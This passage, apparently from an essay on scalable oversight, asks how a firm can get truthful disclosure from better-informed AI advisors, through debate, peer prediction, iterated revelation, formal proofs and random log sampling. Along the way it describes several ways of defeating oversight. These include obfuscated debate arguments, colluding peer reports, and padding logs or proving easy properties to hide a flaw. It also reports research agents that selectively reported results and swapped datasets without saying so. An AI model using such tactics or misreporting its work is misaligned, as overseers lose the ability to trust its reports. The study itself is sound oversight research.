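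An ideal opponent can always find the bad schedule, but a real one may have good statistical evidence that a bad schedule exists without knowing where it is. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this.

Suppose the dishonest agent divides the schedules into 100 groups and claims that every group is safe. The honest agent knows this is false, but the judge wants to know which group is unsafe. If only one is unsafe and the honest agent has to guess, it picks a safe group 99 times in 100 and loses. The dishonest agent doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, only to build an argument in which the flaw is hard to find. The judge can't reject every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because honest agents need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent could call those flawed.

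Here the third condition in Milgrom and Roberts's result fails. The rival knows the conclusion is false and would gain by showing it, but can't prove it to the judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each group a 99% chance of being safe. If one group in a hundred is bad, this fairly describes what the estimator knows and is enough to defeat the claim that all the groups are safe. If the prover can't tell the bad group from the others, it can't find an estimate that is far off.

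Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to be true is not stable, since lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The honest debater therefore has to find a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important truths have one. The guarantee also doesn't cover an honest debater with much less computing power than its opponent.

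### Judges who know less than the debaters

In most experiments on debate, the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges hadn't seen. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time.

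Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the story, so the debaters had some hard evidence to choose from. Weaker models judging the debates reached 76% accuracy, up from 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, up from 60%. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one.

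The advantage seems to depend on the advisors having information that the judge lacks. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single advisor assigned a side at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the debaters differed from the judge only in being more capable.

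In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a growing gap in ability affects oversight. They fitted curves to games between models of different strengths, measured on the Elo scale used for chess players. They estimated that with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in their debate game, and less often as the overseen systems grew stronger. The estimate for spotting a backdoor in computer code was 10.0%.

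None of this tests whether a rival can expose an omission that the judge lacks the concepts to understand, which is what the battery maker most needs to know. A judge who hasn't read a story still understands a sentence quoted from it. But no chemist has described the slow reaction, so the rival would have to explain an unfamiliar mechanism while an opponent tried hard to make the explanation sound absurd. The rival may do best to skip the chemistry and point to an outcome the engineers can check, such as a cell that failed early. Even if debate succeeded completely, it might not elicit everything a model knows, for the reasons Christiano and colleagues gave in discussing the vault.

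### Scoring advisors by each other's answers

*Peer prediction* scores each person by how much their report helps to predict someone else's, so it doesn't need a judge who understands the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for settings like product reviews, where nobody can check who is right.

Suppose half of all coatings are good, and two agents each run a private test that is right 80% of the time. If both report honestly, the second agent says "good" 68% of the time when the first does, up from 50% overall. Suppose the scoring rule uses these figures to turn each of the first agent's reports into a prediction of the second's, and scores the prediction by its logarithmic improvement over a 50% guess. If the second agent is honest, the first scores on average about 0.10 bits per report by being honest too, about -0.10 by calling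 every coating good, and about -0.30 by reporting the opposite of what it found.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it with a reward based on peer prediction. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that computed the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters. They also compared peer prediction with the common practice of having one model grade another. The graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than a hundredfold.

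This is the property a receiver wants when its advisors know far more than it does, and the method doesn't require them to have opposed interests. But it rewards only knowledge that advisors share. If only one advisor knows about the slow reaction, nothing the others write depends on it, so mentioning it earns no reward. If two know, each gains by mentioning the reaction only if it expects the other to mention it too.

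Agents can also agree on the wrong things. If both called every coating good, their reports would always match, and each would earn about 0.44 bits per report, more than four times the reward for honest testing. Two copies of the same model could settle on such a rule without communicating.

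## When an advisor gains by revealing what the receiver has not imagined

If the battery maker can't find a rival that knows about the slow reaction, it has to rely on its own agent to mention the reaction. The agent has no reason to raise a possibility that would shrink the order. But the agent will raise some new possibilities without being promised a reward, because they would enlarge the order.

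### Costs outside the buyer's range

Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who hires a supplier without knowing the supplier's costs. One of their examples is an economics professor who wants a contractor to remodel her house. She knows that contractors' costs vary, but she has never thought of some of the things that drive them. Before she makes an offer, the contractor can tell her that costs outside the range she has considered exist. She then knows that the range is wider than she thought, but not what his own costs are.

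Suppose a supplier that applies the coating has a cost of $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 per cell. The battery maker values a coated cell at $5 and offers a single price in whole dollars. (Francetich and Schipper use the same three costs in an example, but their buyer offers a menu of quantities and payments.)

At first the firm has thought only of supplier costs of $0.99 and $1.99, which it considers equally likely. It offers $2, because an offer of $1 would risk a refusal. A supplier with a cost of $2.99 has to turn this down, so it explains what can push costs that high. If the firm now gives the new cost a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its best offer is $3, and the expensive supplier gets the work. The cheaper suppliers would also have gained by revealing the high cost, since the new offer would earn them an extra dollar per cell.

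Now suppose the firm has thought only of $1.99 and $2.99. It offers $3, and a supplier with a cost of $0.99 makes $2.01 per cell. If the firm learned that costs could be that low, and gave this a probability of one half, it would do best to cut its offer to $2. Every supplier would then earn a dollar less per cell or lose the work, so none of them mentions the possibility.

Francetich and Schipper's general results follow this pattern. If the buyer is unaware only of higher costs, every supplier with such a cost speaks up, because otherwise the buyer wouldn't hire them. When there are three possible costs and the buyer is unaware of the highest, the two cheaper suppliers also gain by speaking up, since they look better beside an expensive one. With more than three possible costs, a cheap supplier can lose by speaking up, because the buyer may concentrate on the expensive suppliers and stop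 offering a contract that suits the cheap one. If the buyer is unaware only of lower costs, no supplier speaks up.

The battery maker can therefore expect to hear about unimagined reasons to pay more, but not about reasons to pay less. An advisor may also reveal only part of what the receiver has not imagined. Francetich and Schipper describe two models in which a manager decides how much freedom to give a better-informed agent. In one, the agent reveals only the most extreme options, and in the other it reveals only some of the circumstances the manager has missed.

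### A default that only the expert can give up

The receiver can hear more than this only by changing what the advisor gains by speaking. Piermont shows how in the example of the investor who hasn't thought of exchange rates and the broker who has. The broker's payoff depends only on which asset the investor holds, perhaps because some assets pay a higher commission. The two exchange rates are equally likely.

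| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's payoff, favourable rate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Investor's payoff, unfavourable rate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Broker's payoff, either rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The investor goes by the averages and picks B, which pays him 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates and he could then choose freely, he would hold A when the rate was favourable and B when it was not. That would pay him 5 and the broker only 1, so she says nothing.

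Piermont's remedy is a procedure called *iterated revelation*:

1. The investor commits to a default plan, using only what he already understands.
2. The broker either reveals something new or stops. If she stops, the default takes effect.
3. After a revelation, the investor proposes a new plan, which can make use of what he has just learned.
4. If the broker accepts the proposal, it becomes the default and they return to step 2. If she rejects it, the old default takes effect.

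With B as the default, the broker can't get less than 2, so she can safely explain exchange rates. The investor can then choose from nine plans, since he can pair any asset at one rate with any asset at the other. His best plan that still gives the broker at least 2 is to hold C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one. It pays him 4 and her 3, so both do better than if she had stayed silent.

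Piermont calls the broker's extra payoff an *awareness rent*. If the investor had understood exchange rates all along, he would have earned 5 and the broker 1. His ignorance lowers his payoff by 1, and her control over it raises hers by 2.

An expert can often increase this rent by revealing things gradually. Suppose the investor has never heard of asset B either. His default is then A, which pays him 2 and the broker nothing. If she reveals everything at once, he proposes the plan that pays him 5 and her 1, and she accepts because she would get nothing from A. But if she first reveals only that B exists, he proposes B, and it becomes the default when she accepts. When she then explains exchange rates, he ends up with 4 and she gets 3. The investor learns everything in both cases, but he gets 1 less when she reveals it gradually.

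### What a receiver can achieve this way

An expert can always pretend to know less than she does, but not more, because she can't describe something she has never thought of. So no scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure can leave her worse off for knowing more. Piermont proves that this is the only restriction. If a rule assigns a plan to each level of knowledge the expert might have, and never leaves her worse off for knowing more, then some version of iterated revelation produces the same outcomes, with the expert revealing everything. Other outcomes are also possible when she is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. To guarantee a single outcome, the rule must make her strictly better off whenever her extra knowledge changes the plan.

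The investor never has to describe the whole rule in advance, which he could do only if he already knew what the broker knows. In each round, he proposes only a plan he can describe by then.

He does have to decide how generous to be. In the original example, he could commit to A instead of B, which would pay the broker nothing if she stayed silent. After she explained exchange rates, he could offer her the plan that pays him 5 and her 1, and she would accept. But if she had nothing to reveal, he would have to take A and earn 2 instead of 3. The gamble is worth taking only if she is more likely than not to know something he doesn't.

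The battery maker had no good way to estimate that kind of chance when it tried to choose a weight for its catch-all hypothesis. Piermont therefore considers a cautious receiver who wants the best worst case. He proves that such a receiver can do no better than to propose, in each round, the plan the receiver would choose if the expert had nothing more to reveal. The receiver only replaces a plan with one he likes at least as much, so the worst case is that the expert reveals nothing more. This policy is also easier to stick to. An investor who had committed to A and heard nothing would want to switch to B, and the broker would want him to switch too, so the commitment to A is hard to believe.

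The cautious policy gives the receiver as much as he could get from any efficient scheme in which both sides tell the truth and he does at least as well as he would alone. (A plan is efficient if no other available plan would make one side better off without making the other worse off.) This holds even if a referee can enforce any promise. In the example, the efficient plans pay the investor 5 and the broker 1, the investor 4 and the broker 3, or the investor 1 and the broker 4. Only the second gives the investor at least 3 and the broker at least 2.

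In the latest version of the paper, from July 2025, Piermont replaces the default with a shortlist. The decision maker adds an option after each revelation, and the expert chooses from the list once she has nothing more to reveal. The main results still hold, including the one about choosing round by round. In the example, the list would contain B and the plan that pays 4 and 3, and the broker would pick the latter.

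Either way, the receiver gives up the power to withdraw an offer. Piermont's *Eliciting Awareness* (2023), the first version of the paper, gives an example where this is unrealistic. A politician is drafting environmental rules, and a scientist knows that melting permafrost can release methane, which would speed up warming. The scientist wants strict rules in all circumstances. If she told the politician about the methane, he could relax the rules in the cases where they matter less, so she may keep it to herself. A politician could hardly promise to let the scientist choose which draft becomes law, and without such a promise no scheme can guarantee that she reveals everything. A firm could make such a promise more easily, because it can sign a contract that neither side can change alone.

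The results also require the expert to know everything the receiver knows. The battery maker's agent may not, since the firm may know things about its own factory that the agent doesn't. Suppose the firm alone knows of a plan that would pay it 1 and the agent 2, while the agent alone knows of one that would pay the firm 2 and the agent 1. If both revealed their plans, an efficient referee would have to pick one of them. If the referee would pick the firm's plan, the firm does better by keeping it secret, so that the referee has to pick the agent's. If the referee would pick the agent's plan, the agent has the same reason to keep it secret. Piermont uses this case to show that when each side knows something the other doesn't, there may be no scheme that is both truthful and efficient.

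### Paying several suppliers for what they know

Payments can avoid this problem, because a referee who can move money between the parties doesn't have to reward them through the choice of plan. Pram and Schipper's auction, in which a mediator passes on every consideration the bidders raise, relies on such payments.

An example in Pram and Schipper (2025), *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, shows what the mediator adds. A project has three cost items, say drying, sealing and waste disposal. The first of two suppliers has thought only of drying and sealing, and bids 23 + 41 = 64. The second has thought only of sealing and waste disposal, and bids 38 + 29 = 67. An ordinary auction would give the work to the first supplier.

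The mediator instead announces all three items, and each supplier has to price the one it missed without changing its earlier figures. The first adds 16 for waste disposal, which brings its bid to 80. If the second adds 10 for drying, its bid is 77, so it is the cheaper supplier and wins the work. The buyer pays it the second-lowest bid, 80.

Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes the bonus for raising new considerations. The buyer pays it if a single supplier is the first to report everything that ends up on the mediator's list. The amount reflects how much that supplier's contribution could matter to everyone's welfare. Neither supplier in the example would earn the bonus, because each contributed something the other had missed. Pram and Schipper prove that, as far as each participant can foresee at the time, it does best by reporting its costs and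 awareness truthfully, whatever the others do. Their proof doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities to things they haven't thought of.

Outside procurement, the other participants pay for the bonus, so the scheme never runs a deficit. This undercuts the common excuse that a project went over budget because of unforeseen problems. But people who suspect there are things they haven't thought of may be reluctant to join, since they could have to pay for what others reveal.

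Mentioning a possibility can be enough, as it was with the certificate that only named the second feature. Pram and Schipper describe a builder who says that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. A buyer who had never thought of bombs can now ask every bidder what such a discovery would cost. The battery maker would benefit similarly if a supplier put the slow reaction on the mediator's list. The firm could then ask each supplier to prove that its coating doesn't react, and treat silence as bad news. Premise 3, that the receiver can list the relevant facts, would then hold for that reaction.

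Getting a supplier to raise a hidden hazard is difficult. Pram and Schipper assume that each participant's payoff depends on its own costs and values, not on facts that only another participant knows. That assumption fails here, because the supplier knows whether its coating reacts and the firm bears the loss. A supplier with an immune coating might gladly raise the subject, but one whose coating reacts could earn a bonus and lose the contract. Bonuses also work only on advisors that want money. The battery maker's agent wants the firm to accept its recommendation, so paying its developer might not change what it reports.

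### Judging a possibility after hearing it

Piermont's investor doesn't need to think of exchange rates in advance, but once he hears about them, he has to work out what every new plan would pay him. For many hazards, including the slow reaction, it is reasonable to assume that the receiver can do this.

New options are more of a problem. Suppose the agent reveals that a new electrolyte would make the coating last twice as long. Piermont's investor knows the correct average payoff of every plan he can describe, even one he has just learned about. But the battery maker has no experience with the electrolyte, so its estimate is based only on what the agent has told it. The more unfamiliar the options an agent can reveal, the less likely the firm is to know their average payoffs.

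The receiver must also know what the advisor wants. If the investor misjudged the broker's payoffs and proposed the plan that pays 5 and 1, she would reject it, the procedure would end, and he would earn 3 instead of 4. A firm that didn't understand its agent's motives could easily make this kind of mistake.

An outside expert could help with the first problem. Pram and Schipper, as well as Francetich and Schipper, discuss a scheme that Herweg and Schmidt proposed in 2020 for a buyer whose design may contain flaws that the sellers have noticed. A neutral arbitrator handles the reports, and an industry expert verifies the cost of fixing each flaw. The scheme rewards a seller for finding flaws in the buyer's design, which is easier to arrange than rewarding a seller for finding flaws in its own product. It also requires people to agree afterwards on whether something was a flaw, but Francetich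 and Schipper cite empirical studies of contracts in which the parties often disagreed.

### Giving the agent a veto

Under iterated revelation, the battery maker would commit to an order and could change it only with the agent's consent. In Piermont's model this commitment does the receiver little harm, because nothing he learns can make him regret the default. But if a university laboratory discovered the slow reaction after the battery maker had committed to the coating, the battery maker would want to cancel, and the agent could refuse.

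The firm might exempt safety from the veto, so that it could always cancel an order if it learned of a danger. An agent that revealed a danger would then lose its order, just as it would without the scheme. The exemption therefore removes the agent's reason to disclose the facts the firm most needs to know.

The firm could instead make the default small, say a trial order for five units, to limit what the agent could force it to accept. But after a favourable revelation the firm would want to place a larger order, and once the agent accepted that order, the agent could veto changes to it. An agent that was good at finding new options could build up its guaranteed share one revelation at a time, as the broker did by mentioning asset B first. The firm would be letting a system that understands the business better than its owners do block their decisions. This is a much larger concession than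 letting a broker hold an investor to a contract, particularly if the firm can't be sure of the system's goals.

### When the news is bad for the default

Piermont's model leaves out revelations like the slow reaction, which lower the value of the default. If the firm is unaware of the reaction, it orders 20 units of L*, the short-lived coating with the reaction, but it would order 10 if it knew. Suppose the firm commits to 20 units and gives the agent a veto over changes. If the agent reveals the reaction, the firm will ask to cut the order, the agent will refuse, and the firm will still have to buy 20 units. The agent therefore neither gains nor loses by revealing the reaction.

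The firm could buy the agent's consent. Say the coating's supplier, whose interests the agent serves, makes $1,000 on each unit, and each of the ten excess units would cost the firm $5,000 in failed cells. The firm could then pay the supplier $12,000 to accept an order of ten. The supplier would earn $22,000, instead of the $20,000 it would earn on an order of twenty if the agent stayed silent, and the firm would avoid losing $50,000 in failed cells.

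A supplier of the safe version, L0, sells 20 units and earns only $20,000. A supplier therefore earns $2,000 more from a coating with a secret hazard than from the same coating without one. If the agent chooses which coating to recommend, it has a reason to pick one with a hazard it can reveal later for a fee.

The firm can't avoid this by offering less. An agent that knows of the reaction can act as if it doesn't, and its supplier will then earn $20,000. Any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure has to match that amount. This part of Piermont's argument depends only on the agent's ability to stay silent, so it still applies when the news is bad for the default.

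The agent does have a reason to speak if it knows of a remedy that it can profit from. If the supplier sells an electrolyte without the additive, the agent can reveal the reaction, keep the order for 20 units of coating, and sell the electrolyte too. If the supplier has no remedy to sell, the firm has to pay at least as much for the truth as the supplier would earn from silence, unless something makes silence less profitable, such as a penalty if the reaction is later discovered.

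## Protections that do not require knowing what was left out

The battery maker can also protect itself in ways that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. It can ask for a conclusion that no omitted fact could overturn, or choose for itself which of the agent's results to look at.

### Why omissions can't undermine a proof

Test reports support a conclusion by *induction*. Fifty safe charging schedules make it likely that the other schedules are safe too, but this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so one further fact can overturn it. In a valid *deduction*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and learning another fact can't change that. Probabilities show the same difference. If the evidence *E* makes a conclusion *C* certain, so that *P*(*C* | *E*) = 1, then

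*P*(*C* | *E* and *F*) = 1

for any further fact *F* that has some chance of being true given *E*. If *E* makes *C* only 98% likely, there is always some possible *F* that would reduce this to zero. An advisor can mislead by withholding such a fact, but a receiver with a valid proof from true premises loses nothing when the advisor withholds it.

For example, in November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the *permanent* of a matrix, which is computed like the determinant but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix (except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0). For a large *n* × *n* matrix, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of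 about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its bound is weaker, but it is still true.

The related conjecture that P ≠ NP has no proof, so Aaronson's belief in it is inductive and changes as he learns of new results. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and he raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Someone who controlled which of those two theorems he heard about could have moved his confidence in either direction. Demski's adversary could do the same to the mathematician's confidence, but only for statements that were still unsettled.

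A proof also keeps its value however many failed attempts the agent discarded, unlike one favourable test picked from twenty. This is because a false statement has no valid proof to find. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter how unreliable a language model is at writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again.

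Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such checking matters when a proof is too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof Anthropic's models produced that month has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break.

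The battery maker can rely on a checked proof without knowing which outcome the agent favors, what else it knows or how hard it searched. But the checker could have a flaw, and an agent that makes a million attempts has a million chances to find it, so the number of attempts still matters in that case.

### What a specification leaves out

A proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. In software, that statement is the *specification*.

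Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers usually look for crashes by running a library on huge numbers of made-up inputs. Claude turned such tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10^150,000,000. An agent that wanted to hide a crash could choose test inputs that avoid it, but it couldn't prove that no input causes a crash.

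EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, within a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs don't rule out other kinds of bug.

A program that finished normally but returned the wrong answer would satisfy this specification. Programmers call this a logic bug, because the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Nobody can prove that a program follows a rule that hasn't been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs also rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

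Even a rule that looks complete can leave a lot out. The blog kirancodes examines what "verified as correct" meant for lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents built and verified. One of the main theorems concerns compressing data and then decompressing it. A guarantee that this returns the original data would also hold for a program that never made the data smaller.

jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The program's own code had no memory errors. The tests did find two bugs, but both lay outside what the proofs covered.

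For these reasons, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He argues that nobody needs to review the proofs, but someone has to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. When verification took experts years, readers could assume that a researcher with a reputation to protect hadn't proved something trivial. That assumption no longer holds now that AI can produce proofs in bulk. An agent with a stake in the outcome could prove a hundred easy properties of the coating and leave out the one that fails, so the firm should choose the properties itself.

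The part that people need to review can be much smaller than the proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app with about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Well-known mathematical statements are easier to check. When Anthropic had a team of agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a separate program confirmed that their theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library, so the agents couldn't have proved something easier under the same name.

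There is no standard definition of a good coating. Suppose the agent proves that no permitted charging schedule takes the simulated cell below 80% of its capacity within eight years, but the simulation leaves out the trace additive. The proof is valid, but applying it to a real cell requires the further premise that the simulation behaves like the cell. The firm has only inductive evidence for that premise, and the slow reaction makes it false. An agent that knew about the reaction could still supply the proof.

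The firm is still better off than with test reports alone. The specification is a single document that outside experts can read, and unlike the list of facts an agent might withhold, it doesn't grow when the agent becomes more capable. An expert who looked at the simulation might ask why the additive was missing, even without knowing what it does.

Omissions matter again when someone generalizes from a set of proofs. The 123 libraries are a poor guide to how often other libraries crash, because they are the ones Claude managed to prove safe, sometimes after fixing bugs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it couldn't prove safe, which a reader would need to estimate that rate.

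### Certifying a quality instead of its causes

Unraveling can work even if buyers don't know why a product is good or bad. Grossman's buyers want to know how many apples are in the box, and they don't need to know what might have happened to the missing ones. The battery maker could likewise ask for a certificate of how long the coating lasts in its own electrolyte, without knowing what determines that.

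Suppose the four kinds of merchandise last 800 cycles (H*), 600 (H0), 400 (L0) and 200 (L*), and the firm, which has never thought of the reaction (*), orders one unit for every 20 cycles. It then orders 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, as before. A seller of L* used to sell 20 units by proving that the coating was L and not mentioning the reaction. If the firm asks for a certified number of cycles instead, that seller has to certify 200 or show nothing.

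The result depends on how the firm interprets silence. If it assumes the worst coating it can think of, it settles on 400 cycles, because it knows of nothing that would make a coating worse than L0. The seller of L* then shows nothing and still sells 20 units. If the firm instead assumes zero cycles, the lowest number possible, the seller does better by certifying 200 and selling 10 units. The firm then places the right order without hearing of the reaction.

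So the firm has to base its suspicion on the scale of outcomes instead of the causes it has thought of. If it assumed the worst about every unknown hazard, it would reject every coating, but a seller can meet a demand for one number if that number is provable.

Direct proof may not be available for a slow hazard. Showing directly that a cell lasts eight years takes eight years. Laboratories speed up ageing by heating cells, but they then have to assume they know how much the heat speeds up each reaction, and they can't know that for a reaction no chemist has described.

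The supplier could instead offer a warranty, which Grossman's 1981 paper also discusses. The firm earns $1 million from a safe coating and loses $9 million from an unsafe one, so a warranty that pays $10 million if the cells fail would leave the firm with $1 million either way. If the supplier makes $1 million on the contract before any claims, the warranty is worth offering only when the chance of failure is below 10%. A supplier that knows about the reaction would refuse, and the firm could treat the refusal as bad news. If the supplier doesn't know about the reaction either, the warranty still covers the loss.

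The firm has to make sure the supplier will still be able to pay in eight years, since a supplier that expects to be bankrupt by then can promise anything. The contract also has to cover failure from any cause, because a warranty against a list of named defects would bring back premise 3.

### Research agents that choose what to report

For most questions, a research agent can offer only experimental results, not a proof or a warranty. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how such agents select which results to report. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from the first idea to the finished paper. To avoid anything the systems might have seen in training, they invented the task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

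Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three parts. A method learns from the training data, researchers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they use the test data only once, at the end. Choosing the version with the best test score is like choosing the best of twenty coating tests, because part of the best score is luck.

Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. The table shows how often each system chose the best and the worst of the five, as judged by training and validation.

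| System and experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each system used an internal scoring step to choose experiments. That step had access to the test results, and good results raised the score, so either system could mislead people without a motive to do so.

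The systems also made choices that their papers didn't disclose. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data with a smaller or made-up set, and the finished papers didn't always mention this. It hadn't looked at the test answers.

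The AI Scientist v2 had to choose among 20 datasets. It picked easy ones 18% of the time when it couldn't see how well earlier methods had done on them, and 47% of the time when it could. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering measures of success.

Newer models are more capable than the ones these systems used, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But any agent that sees its test results before deciding what to report can base that decision on them.

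Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such flaws in finished projects, half of which had the flaw in question. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

For selective reporting, the auditor with only the paper flagged 32% of the projects that had the flaw and 25% of those that didn't. A flag should therefore raise a reader's suspicion only from 50% to 56%. With logs and code, the auditor flagged 67% and 27% respectively, so a flag should raise suspicion from 50% to 71%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research done by AI systems.

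### Drawing results at random

With a full log, the battery maker can choose which results to read at random. Three passes drawn this way raise the odds as much as three passes on tests that the agent picked in advance, whether the agent ran ten tests or ten thousand. Random sampling therefore serves much the same purpose as premise 4, since the battery maker doesn't have to estimate how much evidence the agent has.

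Suppose 5% of the logged results would damage the case for the coating, and the firm draws 60 of them at random. The chance that all 60 are harmless is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the firm has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one damaging result. That chance is almost the same whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million.

However, drawing a damaging result is useful only if the engineers can tell that it is damaging. If a share *d* of the results are damaging and the engineers recognize each of these with probability *r*, the chance that *n* draws reveal at least one is

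1 − (1 − *dr*)^*n*.

If they recognize one damaging result in ten, the chance falls from 95% to 26%.

| Damaging results that the engineers recognize | Chance that 60 draws reveal one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 598 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 5,990 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

A clean sample is weaker evidence if the engineers fail to recognize some damaging results. If they recognize every one, the firm can conclude from 60 clean draws, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of the log is damaging. If they recognize one in ten, the damaging share could be as high as 49%. If they recognize fewer than about one in twenty, the firm can't rule out, at that confidence level, that every result is damaging.

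Sampling is also likely to miss a damaging result that appears only once, though it works well when such results are common. If a single entry out of 10,000 reveals the slow reaction, 60 draws have a 0.6% chance of including it.

An agent could also fill the log with harmless entries. Fifty damaging results make up 5% of a log with 1,000 entries. If the agent adds 99,000 trivial tests, the damaging results make up only 0.05%, and 60 draws have only a 3% chance of including one, even if the engineers would recognize any they drew. The firm could counter this by weighting each entry by the computing time it took. Hiding the damaging results would then take a lot of computing, which the firm would notice if it pays the bill.

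Finally, the agent mustn't be able to edit the log once it knows which entries the firm will read. The firm could have its own systems record each experiment before the agent sees the result. It could even ask for a proof that the recording software never skips an experiment, since the firm can state that property in advance.

### Recognition instead of enumeration

Under Premise 3, the battery maker had to list in advance the facts the agent might hold. A firm that reads a random sample only has to recognize a damaging result when it sees one, and people can recognize many things they would never have thought of. For example, the researchers who read descriptions of Claude's internal state hadn't expected it to treat an English speaker as Russian, but they saw at once that this was wrong.

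Other facts are no easier to recognise than to list. Suppose the agent's log shows that the concentration of the additive fell by 0.3% over 400 simulated days. An engineer might read that entry, find nothing wrong and move on without thinking of the slow reaction that caused the drop. The investigators in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment had the same trouble with much more familiar behaviours.

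Crashes and logic bugs differ in the same way. Anyone can see that a program has stopped, so *r* is close to 1 for crashes. To recognize a logic bug, a reader has to know the rule that the program broke. The auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment had a description of each flaw it was looking for. Even when it also had all the logs and code, it missed a third of the projects with selective reporting.

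Reading more entries doesn't necessarily help. The calculation assumed that the engineers have the same chance of recognizing each damaging result, but *r* could equally be one in ten because they always recognize a tenth of the damaging results and never recognize the rest. With 598 draws, they would still have a 95% chance of recognizing at least one damaging result, which might be enough to make them reject the coating. But if the slow reaction were one they never recognize, they would miss it even if they read the whole log.

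A larger team has the same problem. If ten engineers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of recognizing a result, at least one would recognize it about 65% of the time. But if the engineers trained in the same chemistry and lack the same concept, their chances aren't independent, so ten of them may do no better than one.

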